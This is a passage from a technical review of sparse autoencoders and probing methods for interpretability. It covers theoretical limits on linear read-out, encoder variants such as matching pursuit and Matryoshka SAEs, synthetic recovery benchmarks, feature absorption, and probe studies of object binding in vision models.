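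The second example shows a worse failure of the SAE. Three vectors point 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the formula gives (0.3, 0, 0). The three vectors add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged and gives (0.4, 0.2, 0). The activation therefore still contains evidence of the second concept. A method that finds the fewest concepts that fit the activation exactly would recover it at strength 0.2, but the SAE gives it a strength of zero. The SAE misses snow in the same way in the toy example of fur, snow and lettering.

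The triangle also shows that the theorem is too broad. The theorem covers any dictionary with at least as many features as there are concepts. An SAE with four features, one for each direction along the two axes, can reconstruct every activation in the plane perfectly. The formula's solution cannot, so it is not optimal. The four-feature SAE would still not help an auditor much, because only one of its features points along a concept. The theorem does hold for the first example, where the formula's reconstruction is exact.

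Cui and colleagues also prove that an SAE recovers every concept if concepts are so rare that almost no input contains two of them, because other concepts then almost never interfere. For ReLU SAEs, the proof also requires every two concept vectors to be at least 90 degrees apart. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such vectors, so an activation of 4,096 numbers could hold at most 8,192 concepts, far fewer than superposition is supposed to allow.

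The proposed remedy changes the loss so that errors count for less in the dimensions that mix many concepts. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised the SAE's interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average across the layers. The score measures how well a written description predicts where a feature fires, so, like the human ratings of ACE's clusters, it covers only what the tool returned.

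### Reading concepts out of a crowded space

A model may hold a million concepts. The relevant theory is compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses it to separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of concept vectors. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with a fixed vector for each concept recovers that concept's strength to within a small error ε, which linear representation does not guarantee.

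Suppose a network has m concepts, at most k of them active at once, and activations of d numbers. Write aⱼ for the vector of concept j, cⱼ for its strength and bᵢ for the vector that reads concept i. The reading is

bᵢ·h = cᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ cⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active concepts and represents interference. In the worst case they all push the reading the same way, so each dot product must be no larger than about ε/k. Fitting m vectors into a space with overlaps that small takes a number of dimensions proportional to (log m)/(ε/k)², which for a fixed ε grows as k² log m.

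That many dimensions are enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of vectors can reduce the number much. Linear read-out needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions. A nonlinear method that searches for sparse strengths that reproduce the activation needs only on the order of k log(m/k). Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear read-out does not change its requirement much, so the limit also applies to the one-step encoder of a standard SAE.

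In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that for 100 active concepts out of a million, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear read-out needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear read-out.

Both figures are rough because they leave out the unknown constants in the formulas. The lower bound for linear read-out also holds only when the permitted error ε exceeds √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 2.2 for these numbers. Concept strengths lie between −1 and 1, so a read-out that always returned zero would never be off by more than 1. The theorem therefore proves nothing about this case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets stricter limits, requiring the error to be below one half and allowing k to grow only as fast as the logarithm of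 the number of concepts, which is about 14 for a million concepts.

Another reason the required number of dimensions is quadratic is that the read-out must work for every possible combination of concepts. For one fixed set of active concepts and random directions, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough with high probability (Vompa, 2026, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*).

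A rough calculation for the same 100 concepts out of a million, in 4,096 dimensions, shows how much this matters. If the directions are random and known, and every active concept has strength 1, the interference on a reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.75 for counting a concept as active, the read-out misses about 5 of the 100 active concepts and gives a false positive for about one of the other 999,900. That would satisfy an auditor, but a concept at strength 0.3 would almost never pass the threshold. In real networks, related concepts may also point in similar directions, which makes the interference worse.

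The calculation also assumes the directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them, which may be the harder part. On artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a nonlinear method worked almost perfectly with the true directions but did little better than the SAE's own encoder with the directions the SAE had learned.

### Matching pursuit

An SAE can also decode nonlinearly if its encoder works in several steps. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, whose team overlaps with SpaDE's, built MP-SAE on matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained. It then repeats three operations:

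1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
2. Add that dot product to the feature's strength.
3. Subtract the feature's contribution from the residual.

Matching pursuit detects both concepts in the toy image with fur at 2 and snow at 1. The image's activation is (1.4, 0.8), and the standard encoder detected only fur, at 1.4, because snow's direction, (−0.6, 0.8), has a dot product of −0.2 with that activation. Matching pursuit also detects fur at 1.4 first, but then subtracts it, leaving (0, 0.8). Snow's dot product with this residual is 0.64, so the second step detects snow. Further steps alternate between the two, and their strengths approach the correct values of 2 and 1.

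Each step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on which features were subtracted earlier. MP-SAE can therefore detect a feature that becomes visible only after another has been subtracted. Costa and colleagues expected this to help with hierarchies such as "dog" and "terrier". Earlier work had found that a parent concept's direction tends to be perpendicular to those of its children, while the directions of children with the same parent can overlap. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality. Matching pursuit suits it because each residual is perpendicular to the feature just subtracted.

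A test of the idea used an artificial tree of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK (a relative of TopK) dictionaries tended to merge the children's directions with the parent's. Matryoshka SAEs, which other researchers had designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations as long as the siblings overlapped only moderately, but it too failed when they overlapped heavily.

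Costa and colleagues also used photographs and their captions to train dictionaries on CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. Most features of the standard SAEs responded either to images or to text. MP-SAE found many more that responded to both. An auditor using a standard SAE might conclude that CLIP represents images and text separately, when the separation comes at least partly from the SAE's encoder.

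Matching pursuit is greedy, meaning that it takes the best feature at each step without checking whether another combination would fit better overall. Costa and colleagues expect it to do poorly where concepts have no hierarchy or are heavily entangled, because it assumes that features can explain an activation one after another.

Vompa compared MP-SAE with TopK and a third design, IHT-SAE, which corrects all the feature strengths together in each round instead of adding one feature at a time. He replaced a model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose.

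| Encoder | Rise in loss, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

MP-SAE did best on both models. IHT-SAE came close on CLIP but did worse than plain TopK on the language model Qwen3-4B, so an encoder that works in several rounds is not always better than a one-step encoder. Vompa attributes MP-SAE's large lead over IHT-SAE on Qwen3-4B to a few very strong features in the model's activations, which matching pursuit removes first. The comparison measures how well the reconstructions preserve each model's predictions, but the experiments with clusters showed that a good reconstruction can come from features that match no concept.

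### Choosing an encoder without knowing the arrangement

Each of these results shows that a certain encoder will find or miss concepts if they are arranged in a certain way. As Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how most concepts are arranged in a large model. The theorems about shared dimensions and linear read-out treat each concept as a fixed vector with a strength, which leaves out curved shapes such as the ones Bhalla and colleagues found for ages and temperatures. Even with a proof that an encoder cannot isolate the middle of three concepts on a ray, an auditor still doesn't know whether the model has any concepts on a ray.

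The theory is more useful for deciding what to try after a search finds nothing. A ReLU dictionary with ten times as many features still consists of half-spaces, so it misses the same kinds of concepts as the smaller one. Training a TopK, SpaDE or MP-SAE dictionary on the same activations tests a different assumption, and a concept that one encoder splits up may appear whole in another. But all of these encoders process one activation at a time, so switching between them does not recover relations that exist only across two positions.

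## Tests on artificial data where the right concepts are known

Counting the concepts a dictionary missed requires a complete list of the concepts present, and nobody has such a list for a trained network. With artificial data, the researcher writes the list first. They choose the concept vectors, decide at random which ones are active in each sample, and add those up to get simulated activations. After training a dictionary on these activations, they can compare its features with the original vectors. The clusters that Hindupur and colleagues built to test SpaDE were a small example.

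### Three concepts out of 3,200

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their dictionaries a simple version of the task. Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 active concepts from a pool of 3,200. The concept vectors pointed in random directions, and the concepts were active independently of one another, with strengths near 1. The linear and superposition hypotheses therefore held exactly. Each dictionary had exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. A concept counted as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

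In the simplest setting, every concept was active in 0.625 percent of the samples. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the concepts. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest entries across a whole batch and so lets the number of active features vary between samples, recovered 3 of the 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three variants still explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would accept as reasonable. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because its stricter limit on active features allows fewer alternative solutions during training.

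Each of these concepts is a single direction, which a dictionary feature can express. None is relational, absent, curved or spread over positions. TopK's result shows that a dictionary of this size can hold nearly all of them, so BatchTopK missed concepts in practice that a dictionary could represent. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept therefore can't infer that it is of a kind dictionaries can't express. The training may have failed to find it, and another variant trained on the same activations might succeed.

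In a more realistic setting, concept frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the concepts and the other variants 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent, much as the simple model of Michaud and colleagues predicts. If a dictionary recovered concepts strictly in order of frequency, the rarest it found would be active in about one sample in 35 at 8 percent recovery, and about one in 1,100 at 43 percent. A hidden trigger is likely to be much rarer than either.

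### Random dictionaries on real activations

On a real model, researchers judge a dictionary by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether those scores would notice if a dictionary had learned very little. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, two open language models, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
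- The *frozen encoder* keeps its random initial weights, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions but must keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most useful feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing some features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

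| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one, on how well a feature's written description predicts where the feature fires. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

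"Match" overstates the result, since no single baseline comes close on every measure. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Take a random starting direction r and a concept direction u perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. A feature with the constrained direction could therefore respond quite strongly to the concept. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which caps similarity with such a concept at about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

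A dictionary with entirely random directions scored 0.69 on probing, just behind the trained one. This supports the narrower conclusion that a good probing score is a poor indication of how many concepts a dictionary has missed.

The same comparison for TopK gave similar results. If the scores can't measure recovery, these results can't show that TopK recovers few concepts in a real model. They therefore don't support Korznikov and colleagues' interpretation that TopK's success on artificial data is an artefact of the simple set-up. Whether TopK's advantage carries over to real models is still an open question.

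### When the sparsity setting is wrong

The dictionaries in that experiment had the correct target for the number of active features (L0). With a real model, nobody knows the correct number. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) varied the target on artificial data with 50 perpendicular concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the concepts and 11 active on average. A BatchTopK dictionary with a target of 11 recovered the concepts exactly. With a target of 18, it mixed some concepts together but got many right. With a target of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts.

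Minimizing reconstruction error causes the mixing. Suppose snow and mountains often appear together and the dictionary has room for only one of them. The snow feature then reconstructs more accurately, on average, if its direction leans a little towards mountains. When concepts rarely appear together, the feature leans away from the missing concept instead, so a feature for French poetry might lean slightly away from Harry Potter. At a target L0 of 5, the dictionary of mixtures had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true concepts had an error of 4.88, so training moves the dictionary away from the true concepts. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a dictionary at the correct solution with a target of 1.8, and its features became mixtures during training.

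They propose measuring the average overlap between feature directions, a check that needs no list of true concepts. Features that mix concepts overlap more because they have some of those concepts in common, and on the artificial data the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once the target L0 fell below about 200, and probing accuracy peaked near the same point. Some of the curves are nearly flat above that level, so the check is better at detecting a target that is too low than at finding the best one. Many publicly available dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

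An auditor who is unsure of the right target should set it too high rather than too low. A dictionary that started with a target of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many of its mixtures.

### Red triangles and the name Lily

The sparsity penalty can also merge independent concepts. Suppose red has the direction (1, 0) and triangle has the direction (0, 1), so a red triangle has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each property reconstructs it exactly with both features active at strength 1. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. A third feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) would reconstruct the red triangle exactly on its own at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 0.14.

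To get that saving, the red feature has to stay off for red triangles. Encoder weights of (1, −1) do this by giving 1 for red alone and 0 for a red triangle. The feature that used to mean "red" now means "red but not a triangle". Researchers call this merging of concepts *feature composition*. A large enough dictionary could use a combined feature for every pairing of colour and shape, and none of them would mean "red".

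*Feature absorption* is a related problem that can occur without extra features in the dictionary. Let (1, 0) stand for female words in general and (0, 1) for the name Lily. Lily is always a female name, so its activation is always (1, 1), and (0, 1) never occurs alone. The dictionary can lower its penalty by replacing the Lily feature with one in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and switching the general feature off for Lily.

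*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on Lily, which had its own feature. Researchers use the term *feature splitting* when the general concept disappears altogether and only specific ones remain, such as features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation.

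In all three cases the general concept is fragmented, even though one feature could have represented its single direction. The fragmentation comes from the training objective rather than the concept's shape. Absorption is the hardest of the three for an auditor to notice, because the general feature's strongest examples all look right. They make its label seem accurate and don't show the cases where the feature should activate but doesn't.

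### Do the discovered concepts add up?

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested whether discovered concepts combine properly. They used the image-and-text model CLIP and computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR dataset, each showing one object with a labelled colour (red, green or blue) and shape (cube, sphere or cylinder). They measured how closely each image's embedding pointed in the direction of each discovered concept, then trained a linear model to predict combinations such as "red sphere" from those measurements. They repeated the test with labelled photographs of birds and with true and false statements. As a benchmark, they averaged the embeddings of all images with a given label, such as every red object. A score of 1 is perfect.

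| Source of the concepts | CLEVR | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| ACE | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The labelled averages are simple vectors, and on CLEVR they combine perfectly. ACE and dictionary learning could have returned vectors like these but didn't. ACE probably missed them for the same reason as with red stripes, since a cluster may form around red spheres and leave no vector for red. Stein and colleagues treated ACE as a k-means method and also applied it to text, so its score probably has little to do with superpixels.

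A method can identify each concept correctly and still fail this test. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a sphere and −1 for a cube. The vector (1, 0.9) detects red perfectly, because its score is positive for both red objects and negative for both blue ones, and (−1, 0.9) likewise detects blue perfectly. But their sum is (0, 1.8), the direction for "sphere".

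CCE, Stein and colleagues' method, tries to prevent this by searching for a group of related concepts at once, such as all the colours. It then removes the dimensions those concepts occupy before searching for the next group, which keeps colours perpendicular to shapes. This worked perfectly on CLEVR, whose labels divide neatly into two such groups, but it did no better than ACE on the birds and the statements. The CLEVR scenes also contained only one object each, so the test measured whether "red" and "sphere" combine but did not cover the harder problem of identifying which of two objects is red.

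### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs, which change the objective that causes absorption. Each SAE contains several nested dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and the loss is the sum of all their errors.

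In the Lily example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general feature for female words. Its squared error for Lily is 1 if that feature is on and 2 if it is off. The extra error is much larger than the penalty saved, so the feature stays on. In an artificial test with a tree of 20 concepts, the Matryoshka SAE recovered both the parents and their children, while in a standard SAE each parent switched off whenever one of its children was active.

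Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B using the first letters of words. They checked how often the general feature for a letter stayed off because a feature for a specific word activated instead. With 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter on average, and BatchTopK needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 percent longer to train. However, 40 active features is far below the level of about 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* suggests for this model, so the sparsity setting may account for some of BatchTopK's absorption.

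*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each feature can have a parent and can fire only when that parent fires. On GPT-2 small, an older language model, Tree SAEs avoided absorption and splitting about as well as Matryoshka SAEs did, but avoided composition slightly less well.

Cao and colleagues also found that firing together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. For example, a feature that fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The political feature was therefore a child of the time feature by the usual criterion. To address this, they also require the parent's direction to point towards the child's concept. Tree SAEs produced considerably more pairs that met both conditions, which is less surprising given that their training was designed to encourage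 this. Tree SAEs also have many dead features, which never fire.

Neither design removes absorption completely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of SAE on image activations from three models, including CLIP. Most of the hierarchies found had only two levels. Matryoshka SAEs reduced "hard" absorption, where the parent feature switches off, but "soft" absorption remained, where the parent stays on but weakens as the child strengthens. An auditor who ranks images by the strength of the parent feature would therefore find the clearest examples of the child concept too far down the list. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) also reports that Matryoshka features can still be redundant or composed.

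### How closely artificial data resembles a real model

Real concepts are correlated and form hierarchies, but the data of Korznikov and colleagues included neither property. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes both. Of its 16,384 concepts, 10,880 belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is. The concepts share 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. The dictionaries have only 4,096 features, because a real model probably holds more concepts than any dictionary has room for.

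They scored features by F1, as in the SpaDE experiments. The best dictionaries, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts. A linear read-out could therefore detect those concepts well, and the dictionaries fell short because they had to find it without labels.

MP-SAE preserved the models' predictions best in Vompa's comparison and also reconstructed best here, but its features matched the true concepts poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, MP-SAE's reconstruction improved while its recovery of concepts got worse. It apparently fit the data using accidental overlaps between concept vectors. This weakens the case for multi-step encoders, at least where the evidence for them is good reconstruction.

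Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four variants on the same benchmark and got a different ranking, with TopK first and Matryoshka last, slightly behind BatchTopK. The two teams used different measures of recovery, and the benchmark's designers did not test plain TopK. The designers also found that Matryoshka SAEs do worse at low L0 because many of their features die, and they added a correction for this. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, so the benchmark results do not yet show which variant an auditor should use.

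Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because a dictionary that fails when the linear hypothesis holds exactly is very unlikely to work on a real model. This assumes that the artificial data is no harder than real activations in other ways, which may not be true. By the formula used earlier for random directions, interference in the data of Korznikov and colleagues has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45 of a typical concept's strength. In SynthSAEBench it is √(34/768), or 0.21, and for Gemma-2-2B with 200 active concepts it would be about 0.29. Interference was therefore unusually high in the Korznikov experiment where BatchTopK found 3 concepts, and the recovery rates from that experiment probably shouldn't be read as estimates for a language model.

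There is better evidence that the general pattern carries over to language models. SynthSAEBench reproduces several results already seen in them, including the gap between dictionaries and probes and the good probing scores of Matryoshka SAEs despite their poorer reconstruction. But its designers had to guess the number of concepts, the strength of the correlations and the depth of the trees, and they warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. Both data sets also consist of separate activations built from fixed directions, with no relations between positions and no curved concepts. Their recovery rates therefore cover only the kind of concept that dictionaries are best suited to find.

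## Probing experiments on relations between parts

Binding becomes a problem as soon as a scene contains two objects. Suppose one scene contains a red circle and a blue square, and another contains a blue circle and a red square. The colors and shapes are the same in both scenes and only their pairing differs, as with the cups and plates described earlier.

Most of what researchers know about how networks store binding comes from probes, which also show what kind of calculation recovers it. Few of these experiments involved a dictionary, so researchers mostly have to infer whether one would find binding.

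### Feature code and object code

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding as a quantity of information. A scene's *feature code* F has a 1 for each property present and a 0 for each property absent. ("Feature" here means a property such as red, not a dictionary feature.) The *object code* O does the same for objects, where an object is a combination of properties. The table lists properties in the order red, blue, circle, square, and objects in the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square.

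| Scene | Feature code | Object code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle, blue square | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Blue circle, red square | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The binding information in an activation Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the object code:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit. Part of the reduction comes from the properties alone, since an image without red cannot contain a red circle. The object code determines the feature code, so this part can be subtracted:

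I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

If the two scenes in the table were the only possible ones and equally likely, the feature code would be the same for both, and binding would carry one bit of information. An activation that was the sum of the vectors for red, blue, circle and square would not contain that bit, so no probe could recover it.

### Why a linear score cannot express "same"

A network can store more than the plain sum and still store binding in a form that linear probes cannot read. Suppose it adds a tag A to every patch of one object and a tag B to every patch of another. A probe reads the tags x and y of two patches and should give a score above zero if they match. A linear probe that treats both patches alike has the form

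s(x, y) = w·x + w·y + b

Its scores for the three possible pairs are:

- s(A, A) = 2w·A + b
- s(B, B) = 2w·B + b
- s(A, B) = w·A + w·B + b

Therefore s(A, A) + s(B, B) = 2s(A, B). If both matching pairs score above zero, the mismatched pair does too. If the two patches have different weights, the matching scores sum to s(A, B) + s(B, A), so at least one mismatched pair still scores above zero. The proof holds for any tags and any amount of training data.

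A quadratic probe multiplies the entries of one activation by the entries of the other:

s(x, y) = xᵀWy + b

If A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), W is the identity matrix and b = −0.5, matching pairs score 0.5 and mismatched pairs score −0.5.

The proof covers matching but not every relation. If each patch's activation contains its horizontal position, a linear probe can detect "x is to the left of y" by subtracting one position from the other.

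### Do two patches belong to one object?

Li and colleagues tested for the matching relation in DINOv2-Large, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They compared several probes:

- The linear probe has the form in the proof.
- The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each entry of x only by the same entry of y.
- The full quadratic probe can multiply any entry of x by any entry of y.
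- The pointwise probes first assign each patch to a class, such as "dog", or to an individual object, and then compare the two assignments.

The full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards and reached 90.2 percent accuracy. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 percent, so the probe eliminated about 64 percent of that baseline's errors. A threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings scored 77.2 percent. The linear probe did clearly worse than the quadratic ones, as expected from the proof. The full probe beat the diagonal one, which suggests that the information is spread over many entries. It also beat the class-based probe, so the activations encode more than the kind of object.

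The signal depends on how the model was trained. The best accuracy was 84.2 percent for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 82.9 percent for CLIP, but only 76.3 percent for MAE, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images. An auditor therefore can't assume that two vision models represent objects the same way.

Whether a model distinguishes identical objects also depends on the layer. In a test image with several identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2-Large distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly treated them as one object. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can distinguish identical patches only by their positions. Probes became worse at recovering each patch's position in the later layers, which may explain why those layers distinguished the cars less well. An auditor who searched only the last layer could miss a distinction present in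 earlier layers.

To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each layer-18 activation that the quadratic probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the same image. They then retrained simple classifiers to outline regions by class or by individual object. The table gives the overlap with the true outlines and the loss on the model's original training task.

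| Shuffling | Overlap, by class | Overlap, by object | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| Full | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Replacing the same part with its average over the true object raised the overlap by object to 37.0 percent. In the middle layers, pairs of patches with a high same-object score tended to receive more attention, though the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.20.

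The rise in training loss is the best evidence here that the model uses the information, because that test involved no retrained classifier. But the shuffling may also have disturbed other information in the same dimensions. Shuffling an unrelated part of the same size would show how much of the rise came from the disturbance alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between binding and other information, and they do not claim to have shown that binding improves performance on other tasks.

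### The signal fades with distance

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without recognising distant parts of an object as belonging together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answers change with distance. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability of "same" for two patches of a large object was 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart and 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 apart. Smaller objects gave almost the same curve over the distances they could contain. The formula

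P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

fits the decline well, where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the signal fades and c is the level at which it stops falling. On a second collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline, while MAE had almost no signal to begin with.

As Singal notes, some decline is unsurprising because nearby patches tend to have similar activations. The floor c is more informative because it appears to reflect the object's class. The probe wrongly joined two objects of the same class more often than two objects of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points. The gap for a plain similarity measure was about half that size. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5 percent for the smallest objects to 61.6 percent for the largest. The overall accuracy therefore hides weak performance on large objects and on neighbours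 of the same class, such as two people standing side by side.

The decline also appears with a probe that Singal calls "linear". That probe computes w·(x ⊙ y) + b, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries of the two activations. This result is consistent with the proof because the probe is linear in the products but not in the activations. It is the same as Li and colleagues' diagonal quadratic probe.

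### Which colour goes with which shape

Binding involves both grouping patches into objects and recording which properties belong together. Huang and colleagues tested whether DINOv2-Large also records which properties belong together. They used eight colours and eight shapes, giving 64 possible objects. Each image contained 18 objects drawn from six colours and six shapes, with every chosen colour and shape appearing at least once. The test images used selections of colours and shapes that had not occurred in training. Uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits. Knowing which colours and shapes were present removed 7.0 bits, leaving 32.9 bits for binding.

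DINOv2 has a summary token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the summary token and on the full set of patches, and used each probe's prediction loss to estimate the remaining uncertainty.

| Activations | Probe | Information about objects | Share of binding beyond properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 0.8% |
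| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention | 36.8 bits | 94.1% |

The deep network had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but recovered only slightly more of the binding from the summary token. Most of the binding that probes can recover from this token is therefore quadratic.

The linear figure of 0.8 percent is probably too low. Huang and colleagues used a quadratic probe to measure the information about properties in the summary token, and subtracted the resulting 5.4 bits for all three probes. A linear probe found only 2.6 bits about properties. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead leaves 3.1 of the 32.9 bits, or about 9 percent, which is still only a quarter of the quadratic probe's share.

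A single activation could store binding quadratically if one part recorded the red object's location and another recorded the circle's. A red circle would be present when the two parts matched, and the proof about "same" applies to two parts of one activation as it does to two patches. One result from Huang and colleagues is consistent with this. They built a version of the quadratic probe in which "red circle" and "red square" shared their weights for red, and so on for every other colour and shape. It recovered only 2.4 bits less than the version with separate weights.

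For each possible object, the probe that reads all the patches scores every patch, takes an average weighted towards the highest-scoring patches, and applies a quadratic read-out. When the object is present, the patch with the highest weight almost always shows that object. A patch on a red circle is both red and round, so the location already shows which properties belong together.

This suggests a way to read binding from a dictionary that has no "red circle" feature. If the features for red and circle are both active at the same patch, the patch probably shows a red circle. But an auditor who records only each feature's highest value anywhere in the image will again be unable to tell apart the two scenes at the start of this section.

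*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) measured what is lost when a single vector replaces the patches. The images showed a small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some with the target's colour and some with its shape. Probes on SigLIP, an image-and-text model, had to predict the target's colour and shape both before and after an edit that changed them. Guessing would get both right 2.8 percent of the time.

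Probes on one vector for the whole image scored at most 3.5 percent, although they were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone. A probe that learned which patches to focus on scored 93.5 percent, and one given the target's location scored 99.3 percent. Averaging the patches dilutes the evidence. If the edit affects 4 of 700 patches, the average changes less than 1 percent as much as those patches do, while all the other objects still contribute to it.

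The gap was smaller on real photographs, where the probes had to predict the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as an upper and a lower animal. Both colours were right for about 4 percent of pairs with the single vector, 17 percent with the probe that chose its patches, and 33 percent with the location given. Even 33 percent is low, so pooling is not the only source of the difficulty.

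### Binding identifiers in language models

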